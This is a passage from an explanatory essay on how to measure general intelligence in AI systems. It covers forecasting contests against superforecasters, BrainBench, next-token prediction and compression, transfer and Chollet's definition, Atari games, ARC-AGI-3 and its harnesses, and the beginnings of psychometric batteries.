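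For the first round, in July 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. According to *Foresight Arena*, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, the public's was 0.121 and the best language model's was 0.122. That model had access to human crowd forecasts on the market questions. The best score for a model without them was 0.136. Karger and colleagues found the superforecasters' lead over the best model statistically significant (p < 0.001).

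Two years later that lead had apparently gone. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters in accuracy. Feigenbaum's sense of "indistinguishable" requires a judge who tries to tell them apart, and this comparison had none. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, runs its language models inside a harness, which is software that supplies their inputs and tools. The harness breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

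A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The test therefore found no clear difference, but it did not show that their accuracy was equal, and the Forecasting Research Institute says only that parity is likely. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to use statistical adjustments to compare them with AI forecasts on other questions. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had an answer, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*.

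Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is reasonable. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, a report on an earlier round, had objected that comparing a single model with the median of many superforecasters was unfair to the model. A median of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast. The human baseline is therefore probably better than a lone superforecaster and worse than a team working normally.

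### Copying the crowd

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market price from ten days before the deadline. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens is in effect a forecast of 36%, and it combines the opinions of everyone who has traded. A system can therefore do quite well by repeating the price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

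ForecastBench now adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculated that a program that submitted the market price unchanged would score about 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. Only the superforecasters and one entry from Cassi looked clearly better than the price, and neither result was significant after correction for the 527 comparisons.

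ForecastBench's organisers also ran their own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. The models scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. Most of their apparent skill came from the crowd, and they would have scored higher by copying the price exactly. Cassi's 5.7-point lead over a forecaster that copies the price is therefore a much better measure of its system's own ability than its raw score.

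When a market question had no answer yet, Karger and colleagues originally scored a forecast by how far it was from the crowd's latest forecast. This measured agreement with the crowd, so a system that correctly saw that the crowd was wrong would score badly until the answer was known. They defended this method by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

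### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids much of the copying problem in its tournaments by hiding its professional forecasters' predictions from the AI systems, or bots, that compete with them. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using the other questions, so that no bot could join the team through luck on the 99, and then compared the two teams' combined forecasts.

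The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are from *AI forecasting in 2026*, and those for summer 2026 are from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
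| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly caught up with the professional forecasters. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems could overtake them by the middle of 2027. In the spring tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, as did the model that was right about the ceasefire.

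Ninety-nine questions are too few to show which team is better when the scores are this close. The spring interval extends about 3.6 points on either side of the score. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so Metaculus would need about 830 questions to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from zero. Even that number assumes the questions are independent. A war in the Gulf could determine the answers to questions about oil prices, shipping and inflation, and a forecaster who guessed right about the war would do well on all three.

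Individual professionals are still hard for bots to beat. Wilson reports that four of the ten did better than every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the team made its score much worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup in which humans and bots compete as individuals. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, which suggests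 that these systems' performance comes mostly from the general-purpose language models inside them.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the tournaments against professionals. The humans who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and the most points go to forecasts that stay closest to the truth for longest, which presumably favours a bot that can check the news at any hour. Luck also partly determines the ranking in a contest with hundreds of entrants. But Liang's bot was leading a separate AI-only competition at the time, so luck probably doesn't fully explain its result. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI start-ups, compares the results with exhibition matches and concludes that the machines are now close to human performance.

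Both contests test short-term forecasts, because long-term ones take too long to score. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one commercial system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a probability of 7%. Nobody will know for more than a decade whether the rate halves, and a single outcome would be very little evidence of whether 7% was a good forecast.

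Another gap is in conditional questions, which ask, for example, how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and about a year later, in late 2026, experts still thought the systems were behind the top superforecasters. A person who forecasts elections and markets well usually has some idea of how one affects the other, but a machine that scores well on ordinary questions may not.

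### BrainBench and tests on past results

Scientists also make predictions when they guess how an experiment will turn out. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test of this ability that uses recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each abstract comes in two versions, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. Neuroscientists picked the version they thought was real and rated their confidence.

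The researchers measured the perplexity of each version instead of asking the models to choose. Perplexity is higher the less probable the text is under the model, so the version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the two versions have perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173, so the first counts as the model's choice. In the published results, the models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the neuroscientists 63.4%, where guessing would get 50%. Both groups were more accurate when they were more confident.

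This is a much clearer win for machines than any of the forecasting contests, but it is weak evidence of general intelligence. A model with extra training on the neuroscience literature did better still, which suggests that BrainBench mainly measures how well a system has absorbed the patterns of one field. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. A model that has only seen reversed text could not follow an ordinary question or do any of the jobs on Nilsson's list, so a system without general intelligence has a good chance of passing this test.

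BrainBench also lacks the main advantage of prediction, because the experiments were over and the abstracts published before anyone took the test. The researchers therefore had to check whether the models had memorised the abstracts, and they reported no signs of it.

The same difficulty affects forecasting systems that developers test on past events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims that its system's accuracy is indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, based partly on 498 questions from ForecastBench's first round. Many of those events had already happened by 2025, so a system that searches the web can find an article written after the event or an old page updated since. *AI forecasting in 2026* says that Metaculus doesn't accept such results as conclusive because many of the papers report leaks of this kind. Cutting off web access would help, but Karger and colleagues warn that developers'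 stated training-data cutoffs may be wrong and that later rounds of training can add more recent information.

### Guessing the next letter

Language models learn by predicting text, and some researchers have proposed text prediction itself as a test of intelligence. The idea goes back to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. A person guesses a hidden passage one letter at a time, using everything revealed so far. In one trial, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right on the first try. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits of information. Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, based on how many guesses people needed when they could see the previous 100 letters.

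The better a program predicts text, the smaller the file it can compress that text into. If it gives the next letter a probability p, it can store that letter in about log₂(1/p) bits. A letter with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a letter with a probability of one eighth takes three.

In 1999 Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist, proposed text compression as a test for AI. He argued that a program that knew the probability of every possible conversation could work out how a person would probably answer any question, and so could pass a Turing test. A compression test gives an exact score and doesn't need judges or confederates. Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has paid people for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. It counts the size of the decompression program as well, so contestants can't hide the text inside it.

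Machines have since passed the human baseline for prediction. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with language models at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in ordinary web text. People did consistently worse than even GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019. Yet when GPT-2-large writes a story, it becomes incoherent within a few paragraphs, and nobody seriously thinks the model could pass a long Turing test.

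Mahoney's argument doesn't quite fail here, because it is about a program that knows the true probabilities, and people are far from that standard. A person can hold a sensible conversation without being able to guess the exact words of a stranger's web page. Beating people at next-token prediction is therefore much easier than predicting text well enough to imitate them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have beaten people because they store more general knowledge than any person, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

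An average score can also hide poor predictions of the words that matter most. Suppose a program and a careful reader both predict the words of a detective story. The program knows common phrases better, so it saves a tenth of a bit on each of 999 words, or about 100 bits in total. The last word is the murderer's name, to which the reader gives a probability of one in two and the program one in a thousand. The program loses only about nine bits on that word, so it scores much better overall without having followed the plot.

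### Where experts predict badly

Matching experts is a demanding standard only where experts predict well. If specialists in some field have a Brier score of about 0.25, a program that answers 50% to every question will match them. In some fields, it may be impossible to do better. The Hindustan Times gives the example of weather forecasts, which become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. In such fields, a tie between a machine and the experts may mean only that the outcomes could not be predicted any better.

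Before using experts as a baseline, testers can guard against this by checking that the experts clearly beat a simple rule, such as answering 50% or repeating the market price. ForecastBench's superforecasters easily beat answering 50% but only narrowly beat repeating the market price.

Where experts are good, matching them is too high a standard to be a necessary condition for general intelligence, as is passing Metaculus' graduate-student exam. Most people could presumably get better at forecasting with practice, as they could at a new job or an unfamiliar game, but a Brier score measures only how well someone forecasts now.

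## Transfer to new tasks

A fixed test measures what a system can do now, regardless of how long it took to learn. Some researchers prefer to define general intelligence by how quickly a system learns something new. Their tests depend on transfer, the gain on a new task from having learned others. For example, a pianist who takes up the organ usually learns it faster than someone who has never played an instrument.

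To measure transfer, testers need two learners that differ only in their earlier training. Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone's 2009 survey lists several measures of transfer, including a better start, faster learning and better final performance. The table gives invented scores for two copies of a program learning a video game, where 1,000 points counts as playing well.

| Hours on the new game | Score from scratch | Score after learning a related game |
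|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 20 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 500 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The second copy starts 300 points ahead and reaches 1,000 points in 20 hours instead of 100. But both copies end at the same level, so a tester who compared them only after 500 hours would find no transfer. Transfer can also be negative, as when a driver who learned in Britain turns into the wrong lane in France.

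The result also depends on whether the tester counts the time spent on the related game. If the related game took 50 hours, the second copy needed 70 hours in total, which is still less than 100. If it took 90, the total is 110, and starting with the new game would have been quicker. A tester who counts only the 20 hours ignores the preparation, which for a language model includes training on a large part of the web.

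### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is transfer to a similar task, such as another level of the same game or a game with the same controls. Far transfer is transfer to a task that has little in common with the first, such as planning a budget after learning chess. The boundary between the two is not sharp.

Even near transfer can be hard for machines. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained programs on CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. After training on 16,000 levels, the programs still did worse on new levels than on familiar ones, because some of what they had learned applied only to the familiar levels.

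Far transfer would be better evidence of generality, but people aren't reliably good at it either. Daniel Simons and colleagues reviewed studies of commercial brain-training games in 2016 and found that people improved at the games they practised, less at similar tasks, and little if at all at distant ones. It would be odd to require a machine to become good at budgeting by playing chess when people don't. But a few weeks of brain training is a tiny part of what an adult has learned, and people do use their earlier learning when they meet a new task. Most tests of transfer in AI therefore give a system an unfamiliar task and measure how well it does using what it already knows.

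### Buying skill

People who want a definition based on learning mostly worry that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know about. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argues that unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge built in by programmers, can bring a system to any level of skill at a given task without giving it much ability to generalise.

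Chollet points out that playing chess well is a sign of intelligence in a person only because nobody is born knowing the game, whereas a program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. He concludes that skill at a task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

Training a system to pass a test is harder when the test requires it to learn tasks that weren't listed in advance. A developer who doesn't know which game a tester will choose has to prepare the system for many possible games, and a system prepared for enough of them is at least somewhat general. But if the tester's games all resemble each other, the developer can still prepare the system by training it on imitations of them.

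### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. For a single task and a single course of practice, the main part of his formula is a fraction:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He defines all three terms using the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that performs the task at the required level is 1,000 bits long. Priors are the share of those bits that the system already has before practice. Experience is the share it gets from practice, counting only information that is relevant and new to it, so seeing the same example twice adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty is the share that someone would still have to add to the best practice solution to make it work in the test. It is close to zero when the test is just like the practice, and close to one when the practice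 solution is almost useless.

Suppose the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. One system starts with 500 of the 1,000 bits and gets 300 from practice, so it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.5. Another starts with 100 bits and also gets 300 from practice, so it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. Both end up doing the task equally well, but by Chollet's measure the second is twice as intelligent on it. The full formula averages these results over different courses of practice and over all the tasks in the chosen range, with more weight for tasks that matter more.

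An employer might well prefer the first system, since it knows more. Chollet can accept that, because he is defining intelligence, not usefulness. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can calculate his formula, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. In the same paper, Chollet offered a practical substitute, a set of puzzles that later became the ARC-AGI series.

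### A sum over every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", had already proposed an even more general definition with Marcus Hutter, who funds the text-compression prize. They collected about 70 existing definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula of 2007 is

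Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment such as a game, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. As Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out, there is no way to weight infinitely many environments equally, so the formula gives more weight to simple ones. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, about the same as a thousand 20-bit environments together.

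Legg and Hutter's measure includes all tasks, so there is no list of them for a developer to train on. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in and has to learn from what happens. A chess program would get almost no reward outside the small fraction of environments that are chess.

Nobody can calculate the formula's score, because it depends on the shortest program that describes each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. The formula also doesn't account for thinking time, so an agent that needed a billion years for each move would score the same as one that made the same moves instantly. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice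 of language can drastically change the ranking of agents.

Schaul and colleagues proposed estimating the sum by sampling games. A computer would generate games in a special description language, choosing short descriptions more often than long ones, and the agent's score would be its average over the sample. The estimate would become more accurate as the test ran longer. They replaced K with a quantity testers can calculate, the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of its running time, so slow games also get less weight. Each agent would have a fixed time budget.

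They also separated learning from performance. The agent can explore a game without being scored, then decides when to start the scored part. After that, it can't go back to exploring unscored. Counting every attempt would discourage exploration. Rewarding improvement would be worse, because an agent could play badly on purpose at first to appear to learn quickly.

Sampling makes the measure usable but limits it to games, and to the kinds of games that the language describes easily. Schaul and Togelius later helped run a contest, starting in 2014, in which programs had to play games that the programmers had not seen. But most researchers kept using a fixed set of commercial games.

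### Atari and Montezuma's Revenge

In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. The same learning method worked for all 49 games, which was a big advance in generality, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each one, so nothing learned in *Breakout* transferred to *Pong* or any other game.

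DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in Aguirre's battery. To get the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross to another ladder, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key. If a program had a one-in-ten chance of passing each of these six steps at random, it would reach the key on average once in a million attempts.

People find the first room much easier because they guess that keys are good and skulls are bad. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such guesses matter. They took a simple game that people could finish in a minute or two and changed its graphics so that players could no longer recognise objects or tell what they were for. With all of these clues gone, the game took people more than 20 minutes. In Chollet's terms, much of the human advantage in *Montezuma's Revenge* comes from priors.

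Researchers eventually got machines through the game, mostly by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring points. The table converts frames of play into hours at 60 frames a second. Agent57 and MEME are DeepMind systems, and their figures are the hours of play they needed to beat the human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, so they may have needed fewer for this one.

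| System | Year | Result | Hours of play per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | No points | About 930 |
| DQN with a bonus for novelty | 2016 | 15 of the 24 rooms | About 230 |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | Most rooms, and all 24 in the best run | About 9,100 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | Above the human score | Up to 360,000 |
| MEME | 2022 | Above the human score | Up to 1,800 |

Other systems had outside help. In 2018 OpenAI trained a program to score 74,500 points by starting it near the end of a recorded human game and gradually moving the starting point backward. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber announced that year, scored more than 43,000 on average. While exploring, it could save its position in the game and return to it exactly, which a human player at an Atari console can't do. It therefore never had to repeat a difficult sequence of jumps to get back to a promising room.

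Aguirre allows 100 hours, and most of the successful systems in the table needed many times more. Some programs learn much faster. In 2021, EfficientZero beat average human scores after about two hours of play per game, but the 26 games in that test did not include *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Language models approach games differently because they have read about so many. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. The game is long and its problems are varied, but players have been posting guides to it since 2004, so the model may have remembered as much as it worked out. *Montezuma's Revenge* has the same problem, because maps of all its rooms are easy to find online. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better example because it came out after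 the model's training data ended. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in it, though the model could have read a lot about the first *Slay the Spire*. To rule out this kind of knowledge, testers need games that nobody has written about.

### Chollet's grid puzzles

Each of Chollet's 2019 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule, which is different in every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires no language or school knowledge, only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another.

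The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts how machines caught up. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without reasoning at length did badly even as they got larger. In December 2024 o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Running o3 cost about $27 per puzzle. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. By November 2026 the best scores were 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

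Chollet and his colleagues think that developers, deliberately or not, had by then found a way to produce this skill too through large amounts of training. A computer can check a proposed solution to a grid puzzle, so a developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that work, millions of times over. The private puzzles stay secret, but they resemble the public ones closely enough for this to help. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 on a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours. The reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

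That suggests familiarity with the format, which is a lesser problem than having seen the answers. Someone who has done many crosswords knows the conventions but still has to solve each clue. Even so, a high score on ARC-AGI-1 no longer measures how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers, so players can't guess what an object does from what it looks like, as people do in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help either.

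The foundation set up its own studio to make the games. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program less than half as long as two separate programs could solve both. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy first levels. The public can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models through their makers' servers, and 55 more are for a contest with tighter security. The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less.

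The score measures efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² for that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a player who matched the baseline on the first four levels but couldn't finish the fifth would score 67%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so any thinking or calculation between moves doesn't affect the score.

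This is a partial version of Chollet's fraction. It measures experience fairly well, by counting the moves a system needs, but it doesn't measure priors. A system that had secretly trained on thousands of similar games would need few moves and get a high score, so the foundation keeps most of its games private.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games. To establish this, it tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, usually for 90 minutes each, and paid them $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and it was eligible for the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level. As many as eight of the ten testers may therefore have failed some of the games, and one person might not be able to solve them all.

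The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. On a hard level that only four people finished, the baseline describes a typical member of that group, not of the public. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the average tester would fall short of the baseline anyway because of how the foundation defined it. The average on the harder private games is presumably lower.

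A score of 100% therefore represents a panel of people who each did well at something, much like the estimated expert score on MMLU. Both scores are too high to be necessary for general intelligence.

### From half a percent to 99.9%

At release, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If each game had five levels, a system could get that score by matching the baseline on the first, easiest level of about four of the 55 games and scoring nothing on the other levels. The score was low partly because the testers stopped a system once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation considers this effect negligible, because such a slow solution would score at most 4% for that level. But a system stopped on the first level also couldn't try the later ones.

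A far simpler program had done better in a trial contest the summer before. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on three hidden games and completed 18 levels. It was a small neural network that could not read text. It learned which actions changed the picture and tried those more often. The scores aren't directly comparable because the games were different.

Language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 for a while. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

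According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. With the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tended either to misunderstand a game completely or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected machines that solved a game to explore more clumsily than people.

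Other companies' models soon caught up. By November ARC Prize listed 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The list gives no harness for these scores. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result, so comparing the later scores with 62.7% would be a mistake.

### What the harness changes

A language model has no memory between requests. At each turn, the harness sends the model the current state of the game as text, along with whatever it has saved from earlier turns. Models like Astra also write private reasoning before they answer, which the harness may keep or discard.

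OpenAI investigated in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and its brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most about 42 pictures, and many games last much longer.

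OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it got too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Astra's results on the semi-private games show a similar effect at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

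| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. A likely explanation is that a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, this result supports OpenAI's account of what went wrong. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

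### Which score belongs to the model?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, not of the model OpenAI sells. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was an error because the older model's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

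ARC Prize also uses the Standard harness because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra did this quite well. It invented a compact shorthand to record, for example, which spot on the screen rotated an object and the order of its next three moves. A person with severe memory loss might use a notebook in a similar way.

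The foundation also had good evidence that scores obtained with harnesses can be misleading. A team at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The team had supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others, so part of the score measured the team's intelligence. The foundation showed that any score is possible with enough human help by building a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

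But keeping a model's reasoning is different from telling it how to play. The features in the Provider Adapter contain no information about the games. OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, and any developer can turn them on. The human testers could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. To compare a machine with people, a test should give the machine roughly what the people had, including memory but not, for instance, the ability to write and run programs. ARC Prize applied this reasoning to a third harness, in which Astra wrote its own maze-solving software. Because the human testers had no such tools, ARC Prize treated the result as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

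By that standard, 99.9% is the better measure of how well Astra learns new games, though 62.7% is more useful for comparing it with models tested in the same way. Chollet told The Decoder that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if the testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The choice of harness matters less when comparing Astra with ordinary people. If OpenAI's estimate for the average tester is right, a typical person scores 48% on the public games, while Astra's lower score is 62.7% on the private games, which are harder. The harness does determine whether Astra also matches the much stronger panel.

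Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Its developers announced that its harness had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. They ran the test themselves, presumably on the public games, which are easier than the private ones and which anyone can study in advance. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do on the private games.

### What ARC-AGI-3 leaves out

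OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim covers only the benchmark. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and repeated this when Astra nearly got one. The test's games are small and completely predictable, and each has a definite goal. Many real tasks are larger and less predictable, and have no definite goal. A new manager, for instance, may have to decide what the goal should be, and an action that works one day can fail the next.

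The benchmark also leaves out the cost of thinking, as do Chollet's formula and Legg and Hutter's. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Prices for AI tend to fall quickly, so this gap may not last.

A more lasting problem, which also affected the earlier puzzles, is that a developer could generate imitations of the games and train on them. OpenAI and its competitors have known the format since the first public games appeared in July 2025. The private games have different mechanics, which makes such training less effective, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has tried it, just as they can't with SAT exams. If a company did train on many such games, its model's high score would be evidence of near transfer to another grid game, but much weaker evidence of how the model would learn a job.

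## Batteries taken from human psychology

A system that solves every game in ARC-AGI-3 can learn small games, but it may still be unable to write a good essay or remember last week's conversation. A definition of AGI needs a wider range of abilities. Aguirre and Barnett relied mostly on their own judgment to choose them for their Metaculus batteries. Psychologists have a more systematic method. For over a century, they have given people many kinds of tests and used statistics to work out which abilities lie behind the scores. AI researchers have recently started to borrow the results.

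### Finding abilities in test scores

The most widely used classification of human abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations between many test scores in terms of a few underlying abilities. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.

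Suppose several hundred people take four tests, with these invented correlations.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Rotating shapes | Jigsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reading | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Rotating shapes | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Jigsaws | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but vocabulary scores correlate much more strongly with reading scores than with jigsaw scores. Two abilities, verbal and spatial, would explain this pattern. If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with the ability it measures, two tests of the same ability should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the two abilities have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, tests of different abilities should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.32. A general ability that contributes to both abilities can then explain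 the correlation of 0.5 between them.

CHC has the same three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a map for a route. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed, and the top level is general intelligence, which psychologists call *g*. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow this structure, though some psychologists dispute parts of it.

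Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If every test taker could recognise a cup from any angle, they would all get full marks for it, and the scores wouldn't correlate with anything. The ability would be missing from the resulting list of human abilities, even if some machines lacked it completely.

### The AGI Score

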